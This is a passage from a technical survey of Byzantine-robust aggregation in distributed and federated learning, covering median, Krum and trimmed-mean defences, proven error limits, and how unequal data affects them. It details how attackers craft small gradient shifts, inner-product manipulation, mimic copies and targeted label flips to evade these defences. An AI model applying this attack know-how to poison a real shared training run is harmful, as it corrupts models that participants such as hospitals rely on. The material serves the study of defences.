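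Different rules are vulnerable to different values of ε. Against the median, the attacker wants false values beyond all the honest ones. In an example from the paper, honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of the five values is −0.1, which is an honest value but has the opposite sign to the honest mean. Against Krum, which selects the value with the lowest score, the attacker wants false values close to the honest ones. If six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers send −0.1, Krum selects a false value because it scores 0.0244 and the best honest value scores 0.0304.

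Both examples work only because the honest values are widely scattered compared with their mean. For the median, *Fall of Empires* proves this in the worst case, where honest workers outnumber attackers by one:

1. The attackers place all their values below the smallest honest value, so the smallest honest value becomes the median.
2. The expected value of the smallest of H honest values lies at least σ/√(H − 1) below their mean.
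3. If the true gradient in that coordinate is positive but smaller than σ/√(H − 1), the expected median is negative.

With 12 attackers among 25 workers, the number of honest workers, H, is 13 and the limit is 0.29σ. The proof covers any distribution with the given variance. If the noise is normal, the smallest of 13 values lies about 1.67σ below the mean on average, so the attack can reverse gradients much larger than 0.29σ.

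For Krum, the distances from the earlier calculation show the role of the variance-norm ratio r. The false gradient −εm lies (1 + ε)‖m‖ from the true gradient, so its squared distance from an honest gradient is about

v + (1 + ε)² ‖m‖² = v · (1 + (1 + ε)²/r).

Replacing the mean honest gradient with −ε times itself shifts it by z = (1 + ε)/√r standard deviations, where r is the variance of the honest gradients divided by the squared length of their mean. When r is high, a reversed gradient looks like a small shift. With 10 Byzantine workers among 51, Krum picks the false gradient when r exceeds (1 + ε)²/1.6, or about 0.76 for ε = 0.1. When r is well below that, the honest gradients are close together compared with their length, and the reversed one stands out.

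The ratio also matters for the first attack, because the shift has a total length of z√v, which is z√r times the length of the true gradient. At r = 100, a shift of 1σ is ten times as long as the true gradient. Both attacks become more effective as r rises, and r usually rises late in training. The guarantees for Krum and the median require variance conditions that small image classifiers almost never met, and both attacks exploit this.

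*Fall of Empires* tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and batches of 50. With 12 attackers, the median failed for the positive values of ε and made little progress even when the attackers sent zeros. With 11 attackers, Krum failed at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but held at ε = 10. The distance formula gives the same pattern for any r between about 0.4 and 11. It also explains why Krum withstood a reversed gradient in an earlier test by Blanchard and colleagues. They had scaled the gradient to a large length, which made it easy to reject.

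In these tests, the attacker controlled almost half the workers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues used ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and found the attack extremely effective with 11 attackers but almost harmless with five. Their version of Krum averages the n − f − 2 gradients with the lowest scores. With 11 attackers it averages 12 gradients, and if all 11 false ones are among them, the expected output is (1 − 11 × 0.1)/12 times the true gradient, a factor just below zero. With five attackers it averages 18, and the expected output is still about 69% of the true gradient even if all five false ones are included. So a server that averages many gradients can withstand this attack without detecting it, provided there are few attackers.

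### Why small biases add up

A single shifted update does little harm, but the harm accumulates because the attackers push in the same direction at every step, while the noise from honest workers changes direction and mostly cancels out.

If 10 of 51 workers send gradients shifted by 1σ and the server uses plain averaging, the average in each coordinate has a bias of 0.20σ per step and random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.13σ. Over T steps, the bias grows in proportion to T and the noise in proportion to √T. After 100 steps, the accumulated bias is about 20σ and the noise about 1.3σ, both multiplied by the learning rate. In the attack by Baruch and colleagues, the direction of the shift hardly changes between steps, because standard deviations are never negative and the attackers always add them with the same sign.

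The model doesn't drift forever if the loss curves upward, because the honest gradient grows as the model moves away from the optimum. Take a model with one parameter, the loss μ(θ − θ*)²/2, and a constant bias of size b. The honest gradient is μ(θ − θ*), and training settles where it cancels the bias:

θ − θ* = b/μ (in size), with an excess loss of b²/(2μ).

If b = 0.2 and μ = 0.01, the model stops 20 units from the optimum, with an excess loss of 2. Lowering the learning rate reduces the random movement around this point but does not bring the point closer to the optimum. Halving the spread σ also halves the bias, which reduces the excess loss to a quarter.

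No rule that uses only the current step's gradients can avoid this problem entirely. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that for any such rule there is a training problem on which the final excess loss is at least of order δv/μ, where δ is the Byzantine fraction. The theorem covers all five rules and holds even for i.i.d. data and a loss as simple as the one above. The limit also applies to rules with a memory if the attacker can take over a different set of workers at every step, because a worker's past behaviour then no longer identifies it as an attacker.

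*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) designs perturbations to stay aligned from one step to the next, which maximises their accumulated effect for a given size. Momentum at the workers reduces the noise that hides the attack, but it also makes successive honest vectors more alike, so an attacker who builds false vectors relative to them can more easily keep pushing in a steady direction.

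Repeating the same shift at every step also makes an attacker easier to detect. After 100 steps with z = 1, a Byzantine worker's deviations in one coordinate sum to about 100σ, compared with about 10σ for a typical honest worker. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* uses such running sums to remove attackers.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests give the attacker somewhat more power than the original papers did. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) calculates z from the numbers of workers and attackers. For inner-product manipulation, it searches each round for the factor ε that moves the server's output farthest from the honest average. A defence that withstands one fixed ε may therefore fail this test.

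Krum has remained weak and averaging relatively strong in later work. In *FedTether*, Al-Masri (2026) trained CIFAR-10 models with unequal data across ten clients, three of them Byzantine. The table compares a small shift like that of Baruch and colleagues with large random noise.

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy, small shift | Accuracy, large random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 68.1% | 9.4% |
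| Trimmed mean | 59.0% | 9.6% |
| Median | 49.2% | 71.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7% | 72.6% |

Unequal data alone cannot explain the poor results in the middle column, because the median and Multi-Krum did well on the same kind of data when the attack was obvious. The attackers in these tests neither cooperated nor observed other updates, so a coordinated attack might do more harm. The methods ranked in the same order with 50 clients, 20 of them taking part in each round: 61.2% for averaging, 51.0% for the trimmed mean, 44.4% for the median and 22.5% for Multi-Krum.

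*Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) also found that the shift hurt Krum and Multi-Krum in particular, though its task was attaching reliable error ranges to a model's predictions. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) reports a similar reversal for an attack tuned to the trimmed mean. The attack raised test error from 6–8% to 13% with averaging, 42% with the trimmed mean and 58% with the median.

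The damage is often smaller on easy tasks. On MNIST, Al-Masri measured accuracies of 98.7% for averaging, 98.1% for the trimmed mean and 97.3% for the median under the small shift. Only Multi-Krum did much worse, at 85.4%. Dezhboro and colleagues tested both 2019 attacks on MNIST in a network without a central server, and their own defence beat the trimmed mean by at most 4.3 percentage points. So results on MNIST alone are weak evidence that a defence can withstand these attacks.

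Averaging does not always perform best. In *Bant*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues trained a model to detect an irregular heartbeat from the electrocardiograms of five hospitals. They scored it by the square root of its sensitivity times its specificity, which is 1 for a perfect detector. When 40% of the participants sent the small shift, the score under averaging fell from 0.956 to 0.125. One reason is the large share of attackers. Another may be the optimiser, Adam, which divides each coordinate of the update by the recent size of its gradients, so a steady bias moves the model about as far in a coordinate with small gradients as in one with large gradients.

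An attacker may not need control over the gradients. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025), the attacker could only change the labels of training examples, and chose which ones to flip to do the most damage to a server that averages gradients. On CIFAR-10 with a two-layer network, the flipped labels also lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean and the median, by nearly as much as the attack of Baruch and colleagues. This is probably because gradients computed from real images with wrong labels can stay close to those of honest workers. Checking that every worker runs the correct software would not stop this attack, because the software computes the gradients correctly from bad data.

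## How unequal data misleads robust rules, with and without attackers

The attacks in the previous section rely on false gradients. When workers hold unequal data, a robust aggregation rule can go wrong even if every worker is honest, because it discards or overrides gradients that differ from the majority's.

### Errors without an attacker

Suppose 11 honest workers train a model with one parameter. Six send a gradient of +1 and five send −1. The average is 1/11, or about 0.09, but the median and the geometric median are both +1. Krum also returns +1. If the server sets f = 2, Krum scores each gradient by adding up the squared distances to its seven nearest neighbours, and it picks the lowest score. A gradient of +1 has five neighbours at distance zero and two at a squared distance of 4, so it scores 8, while a gradient of −1 scores 12. All three rules return a gradient 11 times as large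 as the average. If one worker switched from +1 to −1, all three would return −1.

Karimireddy and colleagues generalize this example. They argue that when workers hold very different data, no single worker can represent the whole dataset, so a rule that selects gradients has to pick every honest worker about equally often.

They tested the rules on MNIST with no attackers. Each class had about half as many examples as the one before it, so the largest class was 500 times the size of the smallest. For the unequal split, they sorted the examples by label and cut them into equal parts, one per worker. The main text reports 20 workers, but the appendix lists 24.

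| Aggregation rule | Accuracy, i.i.d. data | Accuracy, unequal data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79% | 98.75% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% |
| Median | 97.72% | 80.36% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% |

According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the three robust rules learned only the two or three most common classes. The class sizes fit this explanation. Because the test set had the same imbalance as the training set, a model that recognised only the two largest classes would score about 75%, and one that recognised the three largest about 87%. Krum's score varied by several points between runs, so the rule may sometimes have learned a fourth class.

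The way the data was divided explains which classes disappeared. With 20 workers, about ten hold only the largest class and another five hold only the second largest. The six rarest classes together make up 6% of the data, so they fit on one or two workers, which a rule based on agreement treats as outliers.

Liu, Chen and colleagues argue in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning* that the usual assumption that densely grouped gradients are honest undermines most defences. Tripathi and colleagues say that when honest updates form several groups, Krum may jump from one group to another between rounds, or pick an attacker positioned in the empty space between them. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet split at α = 0.1, Krum's mean accuracy under attack was 26–28%, worse than the median's. They also object that the geometric median can settle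 on a compromise that matches no client's direction. That objection seems weaker, because the plain average is also a compromise, and it is the one the server is meant to compute.

### Copying an honest worker

An attacker can make this problem worse by copying an honest worker's gradients. In Karimireddy and colleagues' mimic attack, all Byzantine workers choose the same honest worker and send exactly what it sends. No single message is abnormal, so a filter that examines each gradient has no reason to reject the copies. A server could look for exact duplicates, but the attackers could evade this check by adding a little noise.

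Suppose 10 honest workers send a gradient of +1 and 10 send −1. Their average is 0, and so is their median if the server takes the midpoint of the two middle values. Five attackers now copy a worker at +1, which makes the count 15 to 10. The average moves to 0.2, but the median and Krum both return +1. In general, if attackers make up a fraction δ of the workers and all copy one gradient, the plain average moves by δ times that gradient's distance from the honest average, while the output of a robust rule can move the whole distance.

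The attackers can copy any honest worker, but copying some does more damage. To choose the target, they watch the honest gradients for about one pass through the data and find the direction in which they vary most. They then copy the worker whose gradients lie farthest along that direction. This requires access to the other workers' gradients. Attackers without that access could probably have a similar effect by computing correct gradients on data that all resembles one worker's.

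Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with classes of equal size and 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. These runs were much shorter than the ones without attackers, so accuracy was lower throughout.

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy, i.i.d. data | Accuracy, unequal data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.20% | 92.73% |
| Krum | 90.36% | 37.33% |
| Median | 90.80% | 64.27% |
| Geometric median | 92.92% | 78.93% |

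Attackers who copy one honest worker's gradient do almost no harm when the data is i.i.d., because the copy resembles any other honest gradient. With unequal data, Krum lost 53 percentage points and averaging lost half a point. The comparison has no attack-free run on the same unequal data, so some of the loss may come from the data alone.

More recent results show less damage, except to Krum. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), Wang, Sheng and colleagues ran the mimic attack on MNIST with six attackers among 20 clients. They sorted a fraction of the data by label before handing it out and distributed the rest at random. With 50%, 60% and 70% of the data sorted, the median and the geometric median both stayed above 90% accuracy. Krum fell from 91% to 71% and then to 60%, with a standard deviation of 43 points at the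 highest level, which suggests that some runs collapsed while others trained normally. The two medians did better than in Karimireddy and colleagues' earlier experiment, probably because part of the data was always evenly mixed and clients sent momentum instead of the single gradients used in that experiment.

### Attackers who can only change labels

More spread does not always favour the attacker. Peng and colleagues found an exception when they studied attackers who can falsify the labels of their training examples but otherwise follow the protocol. In their example, some users of an organisation's email system mark spam as legitimate mail.

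The result depends on two distances:

- ξ is the largest distance between any honest worker's full gradient and the honest average.
- A is the largest distance between a poisoned worker's full gradient and the honest average.

If a fraction δ of the workers is poisoned, their gradients have total weight δ in the plain average and can move it by at most δA. A robust rule's error scales with ξ instead. Peng and colleagues prove that any such rule has a worst-case error of at least ξ times the smaller of δ/(1 − 2δ) and 1. With one poisoned worker in ten, the error is at most 0.1A for averaging, while the worst-case error is at least 0.125ξ for any robust rule, so averaging has the better guarantee whenever A is less than 1.25ξ.

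An attacker who can send any vector can make A as large as it likes, but one who can only falsify labels is more limited. For softmax regression, a simple classifier, the gradient from one example is at most twice as long as the input, whatever the label. How A compares with ξ then depends on the honest workers. With i.i.d. data and large local datasets, ξ is close to zero and the robust rules have a much better guarantee than averaging. If every worker holds a single class, honest gradients lie roughly as far from the average as poisoned ones, and averaging can do better than the robust rules.

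This comparison somewhat favors averaging. The limit for robust rules allows for arbitrary false gradients, and a robust rule may do better than this limit when attackers can only change labels. The bounds for averaging and the trimmed mean also grow at the same rate when δ is small. In the very unequal case, the trimmed mean's bound on the final squared gradient is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2δ)², apart from constants. This factor is 1.6 when 10% of the workers are poisoned and 25 when 40% are.

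The experiments used ten workers, one of them poisoned, and three ways of dividing the data. The poisoned worker either changed each label b to 9 − b or replaced it with the label that had the lowest probability under the current model.

| Data | Result for averaging |
|---|---|
| i.i.d. | Clearly below the robust rules in softmax regression on MNIST |
| Dirichlet split with parameter 1 | Behind the best robust rules in softmax regression; among the best on CIFAR-10 |
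| One class per worker | Best of all rules tested, but below its accuracy without an attack |

In the one-class split, the trimmed mean failed on CIFAR-10. LFighter, a defence designed to counter false labels, also did worse than averaging. It discards small, dense clusters of gradients, which works well only when honest workers have similar data.

The one-class split favours averaging because only the poisoned worker has examples of its class, so the model can't learn to recognise that class correctly under any rule. If the worker labels every 3 as a 6, averaging should produce a model that mistakes threes for sixes but still learns from the nine honest workers. A robust rule that discards unusual gradients may also prevent the model from learning some of the other classes.

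Averaging beats the robust rules only when the data are very unequal. When Peng and colleagues varied the Dirichlet parameter on MNIST, averaging was best at 0.01 for every share of flipped labels, and at 0.03 unless the poisoned worker flipped all its labels. These values produce about 91% and 77% of the heterogeneity of a one-class split, by the formula for Dirichlet splits given earlier. Averaging was best at 0.01 even when the worker flipped no labels, so part of its advantage comes from how the robust rules treat honest workers.

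In a separate test by Karimireddy and colleagues, attackers flipped labels in a group of 20 workers with unequal data, and Krum almost always selected an attacker's gradient. This was probably because the attackers had access to the whole dataset, while each honest worker saw only a small part of it. The attackers' gradients were therefore similar to each other and may have been closer to the middle of the group.

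The argument for averaging also depends on the attacker being unable to alter the software. Peng and colleagues did not test an attacker who picks the labels that most damage an average, and the CIFAR-10 experiment at the end of the previous section showed that such a choice can be harmful.

### Attackers who can send anything

When attackers can send arbitrary gradients, unequal data does help them. Wang and colleagues tested several attacks on the same data, so their results can be compared directly. In the table, six of 20 clients are attackers. "Reversed gradients" means the attackers send their gradients with the opposite sign.

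| Rule and attack | 50% of data sorted | 60% sorted | 70% sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, false labels | 94.6% | 92.9% | 90.2% |
| Median, mimic | 92.4% | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| Median, reversed gradients | 91.1% | 75.7% | 36.0% |
| Trimmed mean, false labels | 92.9% | 91.8% | 88.1% |
| Trimmed mean, mimic | 94.0% | 93.2% | 91.9% |
| Trimmed mean, reversed gradients | 82.7% | 33.6% | 10.3% |

Raising the share of sorted data from 50% to 70% lowered the rules' accuracy by about one to five points when the attackers copied an honest worker or changed labels. With reversed gradients, the same change lowered accuracy by 55 points for the median and 72 for the trimmed mean, which ended up no better than guessing. As honest gradients move apart, a reversed gradient no longer stands out, and the median has to balance conflicting groups of honest gradients.

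Unequal data also helps the attacks from 2019. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* recalibrated the small shift and inner-product manipulation to the larger variance of unequal data. Both became significantly more effective and often did more damage than attacks designed for unequal data. Testing a defence with attack settings meant for i.i.d. data can therefore make it look safer than it is.

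Arbitrary gradients can also make a model generalise worse, so that it does worse on new examples than its training loss suggests. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, measured this through uniform stability, the most that the loss on any example can change when one honest training example is replaced. A more stable algorithm has a smaller upper bound on the gap between training loss and loss on new data. Earlier work had found similar guarantees on training loss for poisoned data and arbitrary gradients, but experiments kept showing worse generalisation with arbitrary gradients.

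For convex losses, Boudou and colleagues prove that f workers with poisoned data worsen stability by an amount proportional to f/(n − f). With arbitrary gradients, the amount grows like √(f/(n − f)) once a third of the workers are Byzantine, and at least as fast as √(f/(n − 2f)) near one half. The proof of the lower bound uses honest workers who disagree as much as the assumptions allow. A case with nine workers, three of them Byzantine, shows the idea:

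1. Three honest workers send +1 and three send −1, so the honest average is 0.
2. The server averages the six values with the smallest variance. With one parameter, this is how the rule in the proof works.
3. The Byzantine workers all send 2. The six values 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2 have a variance of 0.25, while the six honest values have a variance of 1. The server therefore discards every honest worker at −1 and uses an average of 1.5.
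4. Now someone replaces one training example at a worker that sends +1, which lowers its gradient slightly. The Byzantine workers notice and switch to an enormous value.
5. The server rejects the enormous value and averages the six honest gradients, which gives a result close to 0.

A single example determines whether the model drifts steadily in one direction or hardly moves. Workers with poisoned data can't control which happens, because they have to choose their datasets before training starts and can't react to what other workers send.

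The proof shows that the two kinds of attack differ, but how much they differ in practice is less clear. When exactly a third of the workers are Byzantine, the expressions are 0.5 for poisoned data and 0.71 for arbitrary gradients, a difference that unknown constants could outweigh. With 49 attackers among 100 workers, they are 0.96 and about 4.9. Below one third, Boudou and colleagues have only an upper bound for arbitrary gradients, so their theory doesn't determine how large the gap is in the range where most real systems would operate.

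### The price of tolerance when nobody attacks

Operators usually choose a robust rule without knowing whether there will be an attack. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, prove that the more Byzantine workers a rule can tolerate, the larger its worst-case error when no workers are Byzantine.

To see why, suppose 15 of 20 workers send 0 and five send 1. A rule built to tolerate five Byzantine workers has to consider that the five values of 1 may all be false. In that case the honest workers agree perfectly, the spread is zero, and a rule whose error is proportional to the spread must return exactly 0. But if all 20 workers are honest, the correct average is 0.25 and the spread is 0.1875. The squared error is 0.0625, a third of the spread. The same calculation for f workers at 1 and n − f at 0 gives

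squared error = f/(n − f) × spread.

| Byzantine workers tolerated, out of 20 | Squared error / spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 9 | 82% |

The server receives the same 20 numbers in both situations, so no calculation on them can avoid this problem. Yang and colleagues show that the problem also affects training. They prove tight lower bounds on how well gradient descent with a robust rule can converge when there are no attackers.

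Setting f as high as possible can therefore do harm. Wang and colleagues showed that when the server overestimates f, both their own rule and a related rule based on clipping remain robust, but the guaranteed error grows with the estimate. If the server underestimates f, some attackers may get through. Overestimating does little harm with i.i.d. data and large batches, because the spread is small. In the MNIST test without attackers, for example, the robust rules lost about one percentage point or less on i.i.d. data.

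### Honest workers with rare data

A robust rule lowers accuracy more for some workers than for others. In the example with 11 workers, suppose each worker has the loss (θ − x)²/2, where x is the value of the parameter θ that its data favours. Six workers have x = 1 and five have x = −1. Training converges to θ = 1/11 with averaging and to θ = 1 with the median.

| | Averaging | Median |
|---|---|---|
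| Loss for each of the six workers at +1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Loss for each of the five workers at −1 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Average loss | 0.50 | 0.91 |

The median more than triples the minority's loss but leaves the majority better off than under averaging, so most participants would tell an operator that the model had improved. A mimic attack can harm half of the honest workers in the same way. In the earlier example with ten workers on each side, five copies were enough to remove one side's influence completely.

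Overall accuracy can hide the damage in the same way. On the imbalanced MNIST data, a model that recognises only the three largest classes scores about 87%, but it would score about 30% on a test set with equal numbers of each digit. A hospital that treats most of a region's patients with a rare disease could be like the workers with the rarest digits. It would contribute computing time and expose information about its patients through its updates, but receive a model that can't recognise the disease. An operator has to measure accuracy for each class and each participant to detect this.

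Averaging keeps rare data without giving it extra weight. It reached 98.75% accuracy on the imbalanced data, so it must have learned some of the six rarest classes, because the four largest make up only about 94% of the test set.

Karimireddy and colleagues describe an unusual update from an honest worker as a valuable source of specialised data. The server can't tell such an update from an attack, so whether it is fair to discard it depends on how likely an attack is. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider false updates unlikely among hospitals bound by contract. In such a group, a rule that tolerates many attackers would probably harm the hospitals with the most unusual data in order to protect the whole group from an unlikely attack. In a network that anyone can join, an attacker could ruin an averaged model for everyone, including participants with rare data, by sending one enormous vector.

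## What the spread makes impossible for any defence

A better rule could have prevented only some of the damage in the experiments above. When honest workers disagree, the same set of messages can be consistent with two different groups being the honest one, and the server cannot calculate which group it is.

### How close a rule can get to the honest average

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues rate an aggregation rule by its worst error relative to the spread. A rule F is (f,κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them,

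‖F(g₁, …, gₙ) − ḡ_S‖² ≤ κ · (spread of the vectors in S),

where ḡ_S is the average of the vectors in S. The number κ is the rule's robustness coefficient. If κ is 0.5, the squared error never exceeds half the spread. The inequality has to hold for every group of n − f vectors, because the server doesn't know which group is honest.

No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). To see why, suppose that a server must tolerate four Byzantine workers out of 20, and that it receives sixteen 0s and four 1s.

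1. The sixteen workers at 0 may be the honest ones. Their spread is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0.
2. The honest group may also consist of the four workers at 1 and twelve of those at 0. Its average is 0.25 and its spread is 0.1875.
3. Returning 0 is then wrong by 0.25. The squared error is 0.0625, a third of the spread, so κ is at least 1/3.

With n − f zeros and f ones, the same steps give f/(n − 2f). If half the workers send 0 and half send 1, the rule would have to return both 0 and 1, so no finite κ is possible.

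The table gives the coefficients that Allouah and colleagues proved for four rules, where r = f/(n − 2f). Their version of Krum sums distances to slightly more neighbours than the original.

| Rule | Proven κ | 1 Byzantine of 20 | 4 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 0.35 | 2.7 | 148.5 |
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 6.3 | 8 | 33 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 4.5 | 7.1 | 121 |
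| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + r)² | 4.5 | 7.1 | 121 |
| Lower limit for any rule | r | 0.06 | 0.33 | 4.5 |

As the fraction of Byzantine workers, f/n, approaches zero, so does the trimmed mean's coefficient, but the coefficients of Krum and the two medians do not. Suppose 5,000 honest workers send −1, another 5,000 send +1, and a single Byzantine worker sends +1. The honest average is 0 and the spread is 1, but Krum and both medians return +1, so their squared error equals the spread. Nearest-neighbour mixing reduces these three coefficients to the order of f/n.

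None of the coefficients depends on the number of parameters. For the median and the trimmed mean, this is because both sides of the inequality are sums over coordinates, so a bound that holds in each coordinate also holds for the whole gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues' older bound for the median grew with the number of parameters.

A rule with a large κ can still perform well on ordinary data. In the earlier calculation with normally distributed noise, 12 attackers among 51 workers shifted the median by about 0.39 standard deviations in each coordinate, which is a squared bias of about 0.15 times the spread. For the same number of attackers and workers, the proven κ for the median is 8.3, and no rule can have a κ below 0.44. These values are higher because the arrangements of gradients that determine κ cause much more error in the median than normal noise does.

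### Two honest groups, one set of messages

The coefficient κ describes a single step. A small example shows that when the honest workers' data differ, a server cannot do better over a whole training run, even if it stores what each worker sent before.

Suppose 20 workers train a model with one parameter θ, and each reports the gradient of the loss (θ − x)²/2. Sixteen workers behave as if x = 0 and four as if x = 4. The server knows that four of the 20 are Byzantine.

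- If the workers at 4 are Byzantine, all honest workers have x = 0, and the best model is θ = 0.
- If the workers at 4 are honest, four of those at 0 are Byzantine. The honest group then has twelve workers at 0 and four at 4, and the best model is θ = 1.

The server receives the same 20 gradients in both cases, whatever values of θ it tries, so it must end with the same model. The best compromise is θ = 0.5, where the average honest gradient has a squared length of 0.25 in both cases, because any other θ makes that squared length larger in one of them.

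The Byzantine workers always follow the protocol, but on false data, so the server gains nothing from checking their software or looking for sudden changes in behaviour. Choosing between the two answers at random doesn't help either, because the expected squared gradient, averaged over the two cases, is still at least 0.25.

The general limit takes three steps. Let f workers have x = z and the rest x = 0.

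1. The honest optimum is either 0 or fz/(n − f). Any output is at least half that distance from one of them, so the squared gradient there is at least f²z² / (4(n − f)²).
2. If the workers at z are honest, the heterogeneity is G² = z² · f(n − 2f)/(n − f)².
3. Using the second expression to eliminate z from the first gives

squared gradient ≥ (G²/4) · f/(n − 2f).

In the example G² is 3 and f/(n − 2f) is 1/3, which gives 0.25 again. Since n − 2f is less than n, the error is at least of order (f/n)G², a limit that Karimireddy and colleagues had already established. More training steps, larger batches or more parameters don't reduce this limit. It vanishes when all honest workers have the same full gradient, because G is then zero.

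A server with trustworthy data of its own can sometimes get around this limit. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, exclude methods that use such data to score workers, because servers often have none. The data would also have to distinguish the two cases. In the example, a clean sample in which every x is 0 fits both equally well, so the server still could not tell whether the four workers at 4 are attackers or the only honest source of an unusual kind of data.

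### Why the breakdown point can be lower than one half

In that example, every worker's loss depends equally strongly on θ, so a minority can move the optimum only part of the way. The server is much more vulnerable when most honest workers' losses hardly depend on a parameter.

Suppose ten of 20 workers have no data that bears on θ, so their gradient is 0 at every θ. Of the other ten, five behave as if x = z and five as if x = 0. Five of the 20 workers are Byzantine.

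- If the workers at 0 are Byzantine, the best model for the honest workers is θ = z.
- If the workers at z are Byzantine, the best model is θ = 0.

The ten indifferent workers are honest in both cases but don't break the tie. Since z can be any number, the error has no limit, even though only a quarter of the workers are Byzantine.

The constant B captures this situation. When the workers at z are honest, five honest gradients equal some value g and ten equal 0. Their average is g/3 and their spread is 2g²/9, which is twice the squared average. The honest workers therefore satisfy (G,B)-dissimilarity with G = 0 and B² = 2. With f workers on each side of the tie and n − 2f indifferent ones, the spread is (n − 2f)/f times the squared average. Such a tie is possible whenever B² is at least (n − 2f)/f, or equivalently

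f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²).

In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues prove that this fraction is a limit on every algorithm. Below it, they prove that the squared gradient can still be as large as

(G²/4) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f).

When B = 0, these reduce to the familiar breakdown point of one half and the limit from the example with equal curvatures. The table shows the factor that multiplies G²/4 for 20 workers.

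| Byzantine workers of 20 | B² = 0 | B² = 1 | B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | no guarantee |
| 6 | 0.75 | 3 | no guarantee |
| 9 | 4.5 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

With four Byzantine workers, raising B² from 0 to 2 triples the unavoidable squared gradient, from G²/12 to G²/4, but with one or two, B has little effect. For the same data, allowing a larger B usually permits a smaller G, so the columns do not compare different analyses of one dataset.

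The proof for four Byzantine workers and B² = 2 uses losses that are less extreme than completely flat ones. Twelve workers have losses with curvature 1/3 and an optimum at 0. Another eight have losses with curvature 3, four with an optimum at 0 and four with an optimum at 4G/3. The honest optimum is 0 if the steep group at 4G/3 is Byzantine, and G if the steep group at 0 is. The honest loss has curvature 1 in both cases, so the squared gradient at the midpoint is G²/4. This construction is impossible if workers' losses curve by similar amounts in every direction.

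### How close gradient descent comes to the limit

Allouah and colleagues also showed that ordinary gradient descent with a robust rule can nearly reach the limit, at least when workers compute full gradients. Let L be the largest curvature of the honest loss and let m be the average honest gradient. Suppose the server uses a learning rate of 1/L.

1. Each step lowers the honest loss by at least (‖m‖² − e²)/(2L), where e is the distance between the rule's output and m.
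2. The definitions of κ, G and B together give e² ≤ κ(G² + B²‖m‖²).
3. If κB² is below 1, the loss is therefore certain to fall as long as ‖m‖² is larger than κG²/(1 − κB²).

If a rule had the best possible coefficient, f/(n − 2f), this threshold would be G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f). That is four times the lower limit, and the condition κB² < 1 would fail exactly at the breakdown point. In 2023 Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule with that coefficient. With the coefficients in the first table, 20 workers and B² = 2, the trimmed mean meets the condition only if there is at most one Byzantine worker, while the impossibility result does not rule out tolerating four. Closing that gap would take better rules or better proofs.

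The factor 1 − κB² also appears in the guaranteed speed of training. When κB² is 0.9, the bound allows training to take ten times as many steps as when κB² is 0. Allouah and colleagues saw slower training under attack, but left open whether any algorithm could avoid the slowdown.

### Where training broke down in tests

Allouah and colleagues looked for the breakdown point in practice by training a logistic regression model on a tenth of MNIST. Ten honest workers each held a single class, and between one and nine Byzantine workers sent gradients with the sign reversed. The server applied nearest-neighbour mixing, followed by Krum, the trimmed mean, the median or the geometric median.

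All four combinations failed once the Byzantine share exceeded about a quarter. The paper's main text puts the failure above one quarter, while its appendix puts it before one quarter. The difference is probably loose wording, since no run had exactly that share. Three Byzantine workers among 13 make up 23%, and four among 14 make up 29%.

A breakdown between those shares would match a B² between 1.5 and 2.3, which is plausible for workers with such different data. Allouah and colleagues present their theorem as the first formal justification for failures of this kind, but the test supports it less strongly than that suggests. The theorem applies to even the best possible algorithm, while the test shows only that four rules failed against one attack. Those rules may have failed because their own coefficients were too large, and a better rule might have survived the same share of attackers.

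The paper's estimate of B could not have predicted the failure either, because the heuristic described earlier for fitting G and B tries values of B² only up to (n − 2f)/f, where the theory predicts breakdown with f Byzantine workers among n. The fitted B² is therefore always either small enough to give a finite error bound or exactly at the breakdown value. With five Byzantine workers among 15, for example, the heuristic never tries a B² above 1.

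In another of their tests, seven honest workers each held a different example from a linear regression dataset, and three Byzantine workers tried four attacks, including the small shift, inner-product manipulation and the mimic attack. Training still converged, though 30% of the workers were Byzantine. It helped that the loss included a fairly strong penalty on large parameters, which adds the same curvature to every worker's loss and so makes the curvatures more alike.

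In a larger version with 20 honest workers, Allouah and colleagues compared the measured error with an upper bound. They estimated κ as the largest ratio of squared error to spread observed in the runs. On a logarithmic scale, the bound and the measurements had similar shapes. But when more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, the bound exceeded the loss at the start of training and was no longer informative. They attribute this to constants in the proof.

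### The older bound with G alone

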